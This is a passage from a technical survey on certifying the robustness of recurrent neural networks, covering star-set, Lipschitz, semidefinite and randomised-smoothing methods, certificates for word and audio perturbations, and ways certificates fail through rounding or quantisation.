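A polytope is a region described by linear inequalities. In a zonotope, each coefficient only has to lie between −1 and 1. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) gives two properties that make stars useful. Applying weights and biases is exact and changes only the centre and the basis vectors. Cutting the set along a plane is also exact and only adds an inequality to P.

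An exact verifier can therefore split a star wherever a ReLU's input changes sign. In the example network at ε = 0.35, the first frame is 0.2 + 0.35α₁. The verifier makes one star with the constraint 0.2 + 0.35α₁ ≤ 0, where h1 is 0, and another with the opposite constraint, where h1 equals the frame. Class A scores at least 0.65 in both, so the radius is safe.

The number of stars can double with every undecided ReLU. The approximate method keeps a single star and represents the ReLU's output by a new coefficient, constrained to the triangle between the chord and the two lower lines. The lowest score in the example is again 0.65, and the method certifies the full radius of 0.4. A zonotope with the chord slope certifies a radius of only 0.310, because it cannot store both lower lines. However, the approximate star method has to solve linear programs to find the ranges.

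Tran, Choi and colleagues applied both methods to recurrent networks in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (2023) and reported that the exact method ran 10 times faster than earlier methods and the approximate one 100 to 5,000 times faster. These speedups depend on the earlier methods used for comparison. If each undecided ReLU doubles the work, a method that is 10 times faster can handle only three or four more of them in the same time. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses the same software, still describes the exact method as often infeasible for very large networks or high-dimensional inputs.

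The exact method also needs piecewise-linear activations, so the gates have to be approximated when *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) extends star sets to LSTMs. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some coefficients can take only two values, like δ in the mixed-integer program. It also works backwards from a set of final states to the starting states that can lead to them.

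### Closing in from both sides

Wu and Kwiatkowska tighten upper and lower bounds on the maximum safe radius at the same time, and their network is much larger than any discussed so far in this section. It classifies actions in UCF101, a collection of 13,320 video clips in 101 classes. The image network VGG16 extracts features from one frame per second, and an LSTM processes them.

They perturb the optical flow, which records how far and in what direction each pixel appears to move between two successive frames. They measure the distance over the whole sequence of flows and consider only perturbations on a grid, where every flow value changes by a multiple of a fixed spacing τ.

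Checking a finite grid of inputs can prove a result for all the points between them if the network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its scores can change only by a limited amount per unit of distance. In the example network, with a grid spacing of 0.2 in the l-infinity norm, all grid points within 0.2 of the input belong to class A with margins of at least 0.2. The margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, because each of the two frames can contribute 1. Each cell extends 0.1 from its grid point, so the margin can fall by at most 0.2 inside the cell, and every point there belongs to A. These cells cover every radius below 0.3. The grid point (0, 0.6), at a distance of 0.4, gives a tie, so the maximum safe radius lies between 0.3 and 0.4.

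In general, the maximum safe radius is at most the distance to the nearest grid point of another class, and at least that distance minus half a cell's width. For flows with D numbers, a cell's width is τ in the l-infinity norm, τ√D in l2 and τD in l1.

Wu and Kwiatkowska describe the search as a game in which the first player chooses a flow and the second chooses how to change it. The players cooperate to find the nearest adversarial example. A gradient-based attack gives the upper bound. The lower bound comes from A*, a search algorithm that always continues from the candidate with the smallest estimated total distance. If the estimates are never too high, the smallest estimate is a lower bound on the distance to any adversarial grid point. Both bounds improve the longer the program runs.

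| Video | Lower bound (l2) | Upper bound (l2) | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer throw | 52.95 | 5,670.31 | 107 |
| Floor gymnastics | 146.61 | 2,100.45 | 14 |

The lower bounds took 1,000 and 1,500 rounds, and the upper bounds took 20 rounds each. A round takes minutes, and improving the lower bound can take hours once the search has grown large. The attack also needs about 30 minutes per frame to compute gradients. The bounds therefore remain far apart, although they would come within a cell's width of each other if the search could finish.

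The lower bounds are proven only if the grid spacing is small enough. Wu and Kwiatkowska derive the largest permitted spacing by dividing a margin by the sum of two Lipschitz constants, one for each class. Their proof requires this condition at every grid point the search relies on, but the formula in the main text uses the margin at the original input. On the example network, that margin is 0.6, which would permit a spacing of 0.6/2 = 0.3. The nearest grid points that do not belong to A are then 0.6 away, and subtracting half a cell gives a lower bound of 0.45, which exceeds the true limit of 0.4. The error comes from the grid point (−0.1, 0.7), whose margin is only 0.1.

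The paper reports neither the Lipschitz constants nor the grid spacing used for the videos. It also does not explain how to convert a distance between flows into the distance between videos that the condition uses. Treating 52.95 and 146.61 as safe radii therefore requires assuming that the grid was fine enough.

### A radius from a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant can also give a radius without a grid. CLEVER-RNN estimates a constant for each frame from samples and divides the margin by their sum. If the constants are proven instead of estimated, the same formula gives a certified radius, which is 0.6/2 = 0.3 for the example network. This is below 0.4 because the first frame's constant applies the steepest slope everywhere, although the ReLU is flat for negative inputs.

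The simplest proven constant is a product, like the error bound for a single tanh unit in the first section. For a whole layer, the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, replaces the single recurrent weight. In the l2 norm, the effect of frame k on the final state is at most the norm of V times the (m − k)th power of the norm of W. The true effect is usually much smaller, because consecutive steps rarely stretch the same direction most.

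### The semidefinite method

Hamelbeck and Schiffer compute a tighter constant with a method called RNN-SDP, which considers all time steps together. It compares two runs of the same network and records what must be true of the differences between them. Write Δv for the difference between a neuron's two pre-activations and Δφ for the difference between its two outputs. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so Δφ has the same sign as Δv and is no larger. Both facts fit into one inequality:

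Δφ (Δv − Δφ) ≥ 0

The aim is to prove that the squared difference in the output is at most ρ times the squared difference in the inputs. The method multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative weight and adds the results to the squared output difference. Adding them cannot reduce the total. If the total is still at most ρ times the squared input difference for all values of the variables, √ρ is a valid Lipschitz constant. Finding the weights that give the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can solve to the global optimum.

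The example network is small enough to do this by hand, because the slope of ReLU also lies between 0 and 1. Let a and b be the differences in the two frames, and p and q the differences in h1 and h2. The inequalities are p(a − p) ≥ 0 and q(p + b − q) ≥ 0. With weights 4 and 2,

q² ≤ q² + 4p(a − p) + 2q(p + b − q)

Rearranging the right-hand side gives

2(a² + b²) − 2(a − p)² − (q − p − b)² − (p − b)²

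The last three terms can only lower the total, so q² ≤ 2(a² + b²) and the constant is √2. No smaller constant works, since the score rises by 2 when both frames rise by 1. The certified radius is 0.6/√2 = 0.424, measured in l2 over the whole sequence. If each of the two frames can change by up to ε, the whole sequence can change by up to √2 × ε, which gives ε = 0.3 as before.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer also let the starting state vary, because controllers often restart their networks from an uncertain state. Their constant therefore accounts for variation that is absent in a classifier with a fixed starting state. In the example, the constant would rise to √3 and the radius per frame would fall to 0.245.

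They tested the method on 100 tanh networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks, for sequences of 1 to 100 steps. To see how loose the certified constants are, they searched for the pair of inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input change. The largest ratio found is a lower bound on the true constant. On average, the certified constant was less than 1 per cent above this bound at one step and about 30 per cent above it on long sequences. A constant 30 per cent too large makes the certified radius 23 per cent too small, a modest loss compared with the gaps between certificates and attacks in earlier sections.

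However, the networks were favourable cases because their training kept the spectral norm of W below 1, which makes the influence of early frames fade. Without this condition, the constant can grow with every step. The experiments also did not test classifiers or report radii or running times. The method can still be applied to classifiers. If the whole vector of scores has constant L, the margin between two classes changes by at most √2 × L per unit of input distance. Using the difference between the two classes' output weights instead gives a tighter constant. But the matrix in the program has a row for every input number and every state, so an MNIST network with fourteen frames and 32 units needs 1,264 rows.

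Ten million random pairs of inputs gave a clearly lower ratio than the directed search, and the gap grew with sequence length. This supports the earlier doubts about constants estimated from random samples. Restricting the inputs to their normal range, which allows tighter limits on the slopes, lowered the certified constant by only 1.1 per cent on average.

The main advantage of a global Lipschitz constant is that it only has to be computed once for all inputs. The radius for a new input then takes one run of the network and one division, while POPQORN has to repeat its whole search. Gates are again the main limitation. The slope of σ(v)z with respect to v depends on z, so the product has no fixed range of slopes unless the verifier first bounds its factors.

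### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on the network, but it certifies a smoothed classifier instead of the original network. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. The noise is usually Gaussian, with the same standard deviation s for every number in the sequence.

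Let p be the probability that a noisy copy falls into the most common class, and suppose p is above one half. Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. However the network's classes are arranged, a movement of length d in the l2 norm cannot reduce the probability below the value it would have if a flat boundary separated the classes. The smoothed classifier therefore keeps its class within the radius

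s × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p.

On the example network with s = 0.2, the noisy copies fall into class A with probability 0.994, so the smoothed radius is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.50, measured over the whole sequence. The original network changes class at (0, 0.6), which is 0.447 away. The two numbers are consistent because most noisy copies at (0, 0.6) still belong to A, so the smoothed classifier returns A where the original network does not. A smoothed radius therefore does not certify the original network, and it cannot be ranked directly against POPQORN's radii because they describe a different classifier.

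Because p is not known exactly in practice, the program estimates a lower limit for it from samples, and the certificate holds with a stated confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all fall into the same class, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius is about 2.46 × s. This confidence level means that the sampling procedure overstates p in at most one run in a thousand. A larger radius would require more samples or more noise, and more noise eventually makes the smoothed classifier less accurate.

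Because the method only needs to run the network, it works equally well for LSTMs, GRUs and networks far too large for any of the verifiers above. The calculation does not become looser as the sequence grows, although a fixed l2 radius over the whole sequence allows less perturbation per frame. Prediction takes more compute, since each answer from the smoothed classifier requires many runs of the original network.

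## Frames, words and sound: what the radius measures

Every method so far returns a number ε. Its meaning depends on which frames may change and on whether a frame contains pixels, a pen movement, a word vector or a slice of sound.

### One frame or all of them

In the example network, the input (0.2, 1.0) gives class A a score of 1.2 and class B a score of 0.6. If only the first frame changes, A's score never falls below 1.0, because the first ReLU cannot return less than 0, so no change to that frame alone can alter the class. If only the second frame changes, the input is safe up to a radius of 0.6. But lowering both frames by 0.5 gives (−0.3, 0.5), which the network puts in class B. A change of 0.5 is therefore safe in either frame alone but unsafe in both together. RNN-Guard targets this kind of failure.

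If the first frame may move by ε₁, the second may move by anything less than

0.4 + max(0.2 − ε₁, 0)

| Allowance for frame 1 | Limit for frame 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 or more | 0.4 |

The maximum safe radius of 0.4 assumes the same allowance for both frames, so it does not reflect that frame 1 could move any distance as long as frame 2 stays within its limit. POPQORN can also certify unequal allowances by giving each frame its own ε in the final formula, where an ε of 0 fixes a frame at its original value. Ko and colleagues recommend this for language, where an attacker may change only a few words.

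A radius for all frames also covers changes to any one of them, but single-frame radii do not guarantee any radius for all frames together. Suppose the margin is ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 0.005 and the input is (0.01, 0.01). No change to one frame alters the class, but lowering both by 0.008 does. Proven Lipschitz constants for single frames can be added to get a constant for all frames together. This is how the example network got its radius of 0.3 earlier.

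If an attacker may change any one word, the guaranteed radius is the smallest single-frame radius. If the attacker may change any two, the verifier has to check every pair. A 14-word sentence has 91 pairs and 364 triples, so it soon becomes easier to allow changes to all the words at once and accept a smaller radius.

### From one frame to the whole sequence

Ko and colleagues give a formula for the overall distortion that a radius per frame allows:

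m^(1/p) × ε

Here m is the number of frames and p is the index of the norm. If every frame moves by ε, the p-th powers of the movements add up to m × ε^p, and the p-th root of this sum is m^(1/p) × ε. The factor m^(1/p) is m in the l1 norm, √m in l2 and 1 in l-infinity.

The result is the distance to the farthest sequence in the perturbation set. It is not a safe radius for the sequence as a whole, because a perturbation of that total size could fall on a single frame. In the example network, the formula overstates the safe distance in two of the three norms:

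| Norm | 0.4 per frame, converted | True limit over the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| l2 | 0.566 | 0.447 |
| l-infinity | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Two other conversions are always valid. A certified radius of ε per frame covers every perturbation whose size over the whole sequence is at most ε, because the perturbation to any one frame is no larger than the perturbation to the whole sequence. A certified radius of R for the whole sequence covers a radius of R / m^(1/p) per frame. Converting an l2 radius from per-frame to whole-sequence and back this way divides it by √m, which is about 3.7 for fourteen frames.

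Ko and colleagues' formula is still useful for comparing perturbation sets when the same image is cut into different numbers of frames, as with the l2 radii earlier. Whether the radius is measured per frame or over the whole image matters even more in l1. For their plain networks with 64 units, the l1 radius per frame fell more than eightfold between four and fourteen steps, from 1.3199 to 0.1578, but the radius converted to the whole image fell only by a factor of 2.4.

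### Pen strokes and question words

Ko and colleagues used single-frame radii to look for the most sensitive parts of an input. In one experiment, an LSTM read handwritten digits as pen strokes, with each frame recording the movement from one point to the next. They computed an l2 radius for each frame with the others fixed. Later points mostly had larger radii. Ko and colleagues explain that moving a point affects only the points after it, so a late move changes the overall shape less. In a "4", two points near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second had comparatively small radii.

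In another experiment, an LSTM classified questions by the kind of answer they call for. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location. Ko and colleagues suggest that the radii could help distinguish important words from unimportant ones. Being in the lowest three is a weak test for a short question, though, because a word picked at random from a ten-word question would pass it 30 per cent of the time.

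A small certified radius can also result from a loose bound. When only one frame moves, the hidden state is exact until that frame enters. The verifier therefore approximates the activations of one time step if the last of seven frames moves, and of all seven if the first one does. In the example network, CROWN's area rule certifies a single-frame radius of 0.6 for both frames, although frame 1 cannot change the class. If the recurrent weight is 2 instead of 1, frame 1 gets 0.4 and frame 2 gets 0.8, so the harmless frame appears more important.

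On an LSTM that reads digit images in seven slices, POPQORN and both versions of Prover gave earlier slices smaller radii. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* attributes this to looseness from approximation error that accumulates on the way to the output. The first slice covers the top four rows of the image, which are usually blank in MNIST, so its small radius has little to do with how much of the digit it contains.

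In the stroke experiment, the starting point of a "1" had a relatively large radius even though its proof has to pass through every time step, so looseness does not explain all the results. Ko and colleagues take the large radius to mean that the starting point has little to do with which digit the writer draws. If the data record the first movement from a fixed origin, changing that movement shifts the whole figure without altering its shape, which would support their interpretation.

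In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that LSTMs had smaller certified radii at the first words of a text, while convolutional networks did not. They conclude that LSTMs are less robust there because the first word influences all the later steps. But they used POPQORN for the LSTMs and a different verifier for the convolutional networks, so the growing slack in POPQORN's bounds could produce the same pattern. Attacking one word at a time would help separate the two explanations, because small perturbations should be enough to change the prediction at a truly sensitive position.

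They also compared radii with LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around the input. In one positive film review read by a convolutional network, the word "many" had a small radius, while LIME gave it little weight. Replacing "many" with "worst" made the network classify the review as negative. This is weak support for the radius, since replacing almost any other word with "worst" might have had the same effect.

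### Distances between words

A text classifier first looks up a vector for each word. A radius around that vector covers a word swap only if the new word's vector lies inside it. Most points inside the radius don't correspond to any word, and if the original word's vector is the only one inside, the certificate is correct but doesn't cover any actual word swap.

La Malfa and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on the maximum safe radius for chosen sets of words. The lower bounds come from POPQORN for LSTMs and a related verifier for convolutional networks. For the upper bounds, they searched for real words that change the class and filtered out replacements with an unsuitable part of speech. When several words may change, they measured the distance over all of them together, whereas Ko and colleagues limited the change to each frame separately.

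They divide every radius by the diameter of the word-vector space, which is the greatest distance that any change to the chosen words can cover. A certified value above 1 means that no substitution, sensible or not, can change the class. They obtained such certificates for single words in some film reviews, using convolutional networks and small word vectors trained for the task.

The average values are much smaller, and the gap between the bounds looks enormous. In short film reviews with GloVe vectors (a standard set based on which words occur together), the lower bound averaged 0.007 and the upper bound 0.646. But La Malfa and colleagues entered the full diameter, 1, whenever their search found no successful substitute. Their figures fit closely if the percentage they print "per word" is the share of words with a successful substitute. The remaining words then account for almost all of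 the average, and the distance to the successful substitutes follows by subtraction:

| Texts and vectors (50 numbers each) | Average lower bound | Words with a successful substitute | Average upper bound | Implied distance to these substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, GloVe | 0.007 | 37.4% | 0.646 | 0.05 |
| Short film reviews, trained for the task | 0.004 | 19.9% | 0.813 | 0.06 |
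| AG News, trained for the task | 0.002 | 15.6% | 0.852 | 0.05 |
| NEWS headlines, GloVe | 0.001 | 34.0% | 0.679 | 0.06 |

On this reading, successful substitutes lie at roughly 8 to 60 times the certified radius, rather than 90 to 700 times. Even this smaller gap is not due only to looseness in the proof, because the search can only use points that correspond to words, and a nearer point that matches no word might also change the class.

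A small radius is sometimes necessary. GloVe places words that occur in similar contexts close together, including "good" and "bad". A classifier that separates praise from criticism has to change its answer somewhere between them, so it can't have a large safe radius around "good". La Malfa and colleagues therefore consider the radius more suitable for vectors trained for the task, which tend to group words by their effect on the class. They also tried counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Counter-fitting raised the certified radius by up to a factor of two with small vectors, but helped less with large ones.

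### Certificates for a list of substitutes

A certificate can also cover a list of substitute words instead of a distance. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let every word change at once, each to any word on its own list. For the film reviews they use, the median number of possible texts is 10^31. They enclose the vectors of each word's permitted substitutes in the smallest box that contains them all, then carry the boxes through the network with interval propagation. Where an LSTM's gates multiply two intervals, the result runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints.

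Suppose that, in the example network, the second frame is a word with the value 1.0 and its two substitutes have the values 0.7 and 1.8. The box runs from 0.7 to 1.8. With the first frame fixed at 0.2, A's score is at least 0.9 throughout the box, so both substitutions are safe. A radius would have to be at least 0.8 to include 1.8, but that would also let the second frame fall to 0.2, which can change the class. The box avoids this because it doesn't have to extend equally in both directions.

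Boxes become looser when a vector has several numbers. If two words have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), their box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the sum ranges from 0 to 2 within the box although it is 1 for both words. Jia and colleagues therefore train an extra layer that transforms each word vector before they draw the boxes, so that the network can learn vectors that fit more tightly. Without this layer, they could not train a convolutional network to a certified accuracy above 52.2 per cent on their development data.

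On 1,000 test reviews, their bidirectional LSTM, which reads each review in both directions, gave these results:

| Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| With random substitutions added to the data | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| With certified bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |

For the network trained with certified bounds, the true share of reviews that survive every listed substitution lies between 63.0 and 64.7 per cent. This range is much tighter than the gaps between POPQORN's radii and successful attacks, mainly because training kept the intervals narrow. That training also lowered the convolutional network's ordinary accuracy from 89 to 81 per cent. The baselines differ between two versions of the paper. In one, accuracy under attack is 8 per cent after ordinary training and 35 per cent after training with random substitutions, while the published abstract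 by Jia and colleagues gives 12 and 41 per cent.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the lists of allowed substitutes. Jia and colleagues allow up to eight nearby words from a counter-fitted vector space and use a language model to exclude substitutes that make the text much less plausible. A simpler defence would give every word the same vector as its substitutes, so that no substitution would have any effect. Because substitutes have substitutes of their own, this would give 19,122 of the 50,000 words the same vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

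### Certificates for deletions and other edits

Neither a radius nor a list of substitutes covers a deletion, because the new text has fewer frames. In the example network, deleting the first frame leaves (1.0), which is still in class A, but deleting the second leaves (0.2), which is in class B.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, certify LSTMs against edits that the user defines in a small program of rules. Each rule specifies which words it matches, what may replace them and how many times it may apply. For example, one rule may delete "to" or "the" once, and another may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies" once.

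Their method, ARC, does not list all the edited texts. It groups partly read texts by how many words of the original they cover and how often they have used each rule. To extend a group by one word, ARC considers two cases:

1. No rule changes the latest word. ARC feeds it to the LSTM, starting from the states of the group that is one word shorter and has used the same rules.
2. A rule changes the last few words. ARC feeds the replacement to the LSTM, starting from the states before those words, in the group that has used this rule one time fewer. For a deletion, it feeds nothing and keeps the old states.

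ARC encloses the states of each group in a box and propagates the boxes through the network with interval arithmetic. With up to two deletions and two substitutions in a text of 20 words, there are at most 21 × 3 × 3 = 189 boxes. If the rules can delete any word and offer two substitutes for each, they allow about 139,000 combinations of edits.

In the example network, suppose a rule may delete one frame whose value is below 0.5. The final state is 1.2 without the deletion and 1.0 with it, so the network always predicts A. If the rule may delete either frame, the box for one deletion runs from 0.2 to 1.0, and the proof correctly fails. Like Jia and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues train networks with their bounds and report high certified accuracy for those networks.

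ARC requires a fixed limit on each rule and a fixed number of words on each side of the rule. The guarantee covers a free paraphrase only if the program can generate it.

### From a waveform to frames

Speech classifiers often convert the recorded waveform into other quantities before the recurrent network reads it. An attacker changes the sound, so a radius around the converted frames would measure the wrong thing. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* starts with the waveform instead and carries Prover's bounds through four stages:

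1. A linear map strengthens high frequencies, fades out the ends of each frame and computes a Fourier transform, which splits the sound into frequencies.
2. The program squares every resulting number.
3. Another linear map adds up the energy at each frequency and combines neighbouring frequencies into bands that approximate human hearing.
4. The program takes the logarithm of each band's energy.

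The linear maps lose no precision. For the square of a number between l and u, Prover uses the chord as the upper line and the tangent at the midpoint as the lower one. These lines are parallel and (u − l)²/4 apart. Between 0.9 and 1.1, for example, the square varies by 0.40 but the lines are only 0.01 apart, so the bounds still express almost all of the variation as a linear function of the waveform.

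The lower line can become negative even though a square cannot, and a negative energy would have no logarithm. For example, between 1 and 5, the tangent at the midpoint is 6x − 9, which is −3 at x = 1. Prover then uses the tangent at a lower point, which is close to 4x − 4 but stays just above zero over the range. If the range includes zero, the lower bound is the constant 0. In a nearly silent frame, this could happen for every number that contributes to a band, and the logarithm would then have no finite lower bound unless the code adds a minimum energy.

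For the logarithm, the chord is the lower line and the tangent at the midpoint is the upper one. The paper's text describes these two lines as parallel, but its formula gives the tangent, which has a different slope from the chord. The formula is correct, because a line drawn through the curve's midpoint parallel to the chord would cross the curve.

Quiet frames are also harder to certify because the logarithm is steep near zero. If an energy of 1 changes by up to 0.01, its logarithm changes by at most about 0.01. The same change to an energy of 0.02 can lower its logarithm by as much as 0.69 or raise it by as much as 0.41.

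Keeping the link to the waveform also matters because neighbouring frames overlap. In the digit recordings, each frame covers 256 samples and a new one starts every 200, so neighbouring frames share 56 samples. Changing one sample can affect two frames, so the frames cannot vary independently. Replacing Prover's lines for the square and the logarithm with constants reduced the share of certified recordings from 86 to 61 per cent at the quieter of two perturbation levels and from 70 to 20 per cent at the louder one.

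### Decibels and other units

Prover measures a perturbation relative to the loudest sample in the recording:

level in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(largest change to any sample / loudest sample)

The levels are negative because the perturbation is quieter than the recording. Every 20 decibels correspond to a factor of ten, so an increase of ten decibels makes the permitted change about 3.2 times as large. A 16-bit recording, a common format, stores each sample in steps of 1/32,768 of the maximum volume. The table converts the levels into these steps for a recording that reaches the maximum:

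| Classifier | Level | Largest change, as a share of the loudest sample | Change in 16-bit steps | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 spoken words, mixed planes | −110 dB | 1/316,000 | 0.1 | 75% |
| 35 spoken words, mixed planes | −100 dB | 1/100,000 | 0.3 | 46% |
| Spoken digits, single planes | −90 dB | 1/31,600 | 1.0 | 86% |
| Spoken digits, single planes | −80 dB | 1/10,000 | 3.3 | 70% |

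For the 35-word classifier, the certified changes are smaller than the rounding error of an ordinary recording, and they would be smaller still in a quieter one. These results show that Prover can carry a proof from the waveform to the predicted word, but they offer little protection against audible noise.

The decibel scale also depends on a single sample, the loudest in the recording. If a click doubles the loudest value, the same decibel level allows twice the change to every sample, including those in quiet passages, so perturbations at the same level may not be equally noticeable.

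Sensor data raise a similar problem. Prover's motion-sensor classifier takes in accelerations and rotation speeds along three axes, 50 times a second. An l-infinity radius sets the same numerical limit for both, although they have different physical units. Rescaling the rotation speeds and adjusting the network's weights to match leaves the classifier's behavior unchanged, but the same ε then permits a different physical change in rotation speed.

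## What a certified radius guarantees, and where the guarantee can fail

A certified radius is a theorem about one network and one input. With all its conditions, it reads:

A certified radius ε applies to one network, one starting state and one original sequence x₀ of m frames. It guarantees that the network predicts the same class as for x₀ on any sequence of m frames in which each frame in a chosen set K is within ε of its original value, measured in the chosen norm, and all other frames are unchanged.

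For the usual perturbation set, K contains all the frames. On the input (0.2, 1.0), the example network satisfies the theorem for every ε below 0.4 but not for ε = 0.4, where the two classes can tie.

The guarantee also depends on the network's starting state. On the input (0.1, 0.3), class A scores 0.4 and class B scores 0.6, and the prediction stays B for every radius below 0.1. But if a program classifies a continuous stream without resetting the state between sequences, the previous sequence could leave a state of 0.3. A would then score 0.7 and win without any perturbation. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* lists streaming classifiers as future work.

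A certificate for two-frame inputs also does not cover inputs of other lengths. For example, adding a third frame of −0.7 to (0.2, 1.0) lowers A's score to 0.5 and changes the class to B.

### What does not follow

A certified radius guarantees that no perturbation within it changes the predicted class, whether or not that class is correct. Prover's classifier of 35 spoken words is right about 80 per cent of the time. A certificate for a recording it misclassifies would prove that small perturbations cannot correct the mistake. Prover's developers leave out misclassified inputs, but Lin and Hong include them, so some of their certificates may be for wrong predictions.

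The theorem does not cover other inputs either. The example network also assigns (0.2, 0.45) to class A, but the margin there is only 0.05 and the maximum safe radius is 0.025.

Changes that seem minor to a person can lie far outside the perturbation set. Making a recording 10 per cent quieter changes its loudest sample by a tenth, which is −20 decibels on the scale Prover uses. Prover's certificates for spoken digits at −90 decibels allow changes about 3,200 times smaller. Most listeners would hardly notice the quieter recording, and the network may well predict the same class for it, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

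A small certified radius does not show that a network is fragile, either. The variant of the example network with a recurrent weight of −1 predicts A for every possible input, but a binary search using CROWN's area rule gave a certified radius of only about 0.4.

### From tested inputs to new ones

Certified accuracy is measured on tested inputs and is only a statistical estimate for new ones. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, for example, DeepPrism certified 100 out of 100 digit images at a radius of 0.005 for an LSTM with 128 units. If these were a random sample of the images the network classifies correctly, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 97 per cent of all such images are certifiable at that radius, but up to 3 per cent may not be. A count of 63 out of 100 would put the true share between about 53 and 72 per cent at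 the same confidence level.

These ranges apply only if new inputs come from the same source as the test set, so they would not apply to recordings from a different microphone or a new group of speakers. Lin and Hong note that even within one data set, their first 50 samples may not be representative.

Getting a proof for a new input requires running the verifier on that input. This works even if an attacker has already perturbed it. If the attacker moved each frame by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the perturbed input, so a certificate of radius ε around the perturbed input proves that the network gives both the same class. When the proof fails, the program can withhold its answer or ask a person. The obstacle is verification time, which was between 14 and 52 seconds per digit image for Prover with mixed planes.

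### Planes that cross the surface

The guarantee assumes that the proof is correct. The proof can be wrong if, for example, the verifier has checked a bounding plane only at sampled points.

In the earlier example of the product σ(v)z, with v between −1 and 1 and z between 0 and 1, the plane 0.289z lay below the surface at every sampled point but rose above it near v = −1. Suppose class A's score is σ(v)z and class B's is 0.28z − 0.001. With this plane, the lower bound on A's margin over B is 0.009z + 0.001, which is always positive, so the verifier certifies the input. But at v = −1 and z = 1, A's score is 0.269 and B's is 0.279, so the predicted class changes to B and the certificate is false.

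Shifting the plane down by its largest violation, as Prover does, makes the proof fail instead of producing the false certificate. The correction needs at most 16 evaluations per plane and loosens the bound only slightly. The published descriptions of Cert-RNN and DeepPrism include no such correction for their planes.

### Rounding

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting first would give 1. Because the order of operations can change the result, a network and its verifier may get slightly different scores by adding the same terms in different orders.

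Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to produce counterexamples to robustness guarantees. For a network trained by someone else, they efficiently found inputs at which a complete verifier had wrongly certified the network as robust. They also constructed a network whose architecture and weights made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. The second attack matters when the supplier of a network has an interest in its passing verification.

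*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) points out that Jia and Rinard's attack breaks certificates for inputs they had constructed, not for the original test inputs. The paper reports rounding attacks that do break certificates for test inputs.

Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the margin, but a search for the largest certifiable radius ends where the lower bound on the margin is almost zero. In the example search with the chord slope, 25 halvings would leave a lower bound of at most about 0.00000001, while neighbouring 32-bit numbers near the score of 0.6 are about 0.00000006 apart. The last few halvings would therefore depend on rounding. Stopping earlier or reporting a slightly smaller radius would avoid the problem.

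Recurrence can magnify rounding errors just as it magnifies slack. In 32-bit arithmetic, a standard worst-case estimate of the rounding error in a sum of n products is n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. A plain network with 32 units and frames of 50 numbers adds up 82 products for each unit. If their absolute values sum to 1, the error can reach 0.000005 at each step. Over fourteen steps with a recurrent weight of 1.5, the growth factor of 582 from the first section raises this to 0.003. Actual errors are normally much smaller, but a proof must cover the worst case.

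The remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the true value always stays between them. Interval arithmetic does this at every operation, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* uses an existing software library for it. Outward rounding requires extra computation and gives slightly smaller radii. It is not enough to round the verifier's results outward if the network also rounds. Jia and Rinard stress that a reliable proof has to account for rounding in both the verifier and the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this issue for certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

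The recurrent verifier Prover uses a threshold of 0.00001 to keep its lower bound on a squared number above zero, and this threshold is also meant to absorb rounding errors. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* describes no similar allowance for rounding errors in the LSTM itself.

### A different model in use

A certificate applies only to the model that the verifier analysed. Developers often change a model before they use it, for example by quantising it (reducing its numerical precision). *Getting a-Round Guarantees* cites work showing that a proof for a network in ordinary floating-point arithmetic need not hold for its quantised version.

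For example, suppose the quantised version of the example network rounds every state to the nearest multiple of 0.5. The input (0.2, 1.0) now gives A a score of 1.0, so the class is still A. But the perturbed input (−0.1, 0.7) gives a state of 0.7, which rounds to 0.5. This is below B's score of 0.6, so the class changes to B. The perturbation is only 0.3, well within the original network's safe radius.

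A trained GRU can compute a different function after a developer moves it to other software, even if the weights stay the same and no precision is lost. This happens when the original software applies the reset gate before the matrix multiplication and the new software applies it after, or vice versa.

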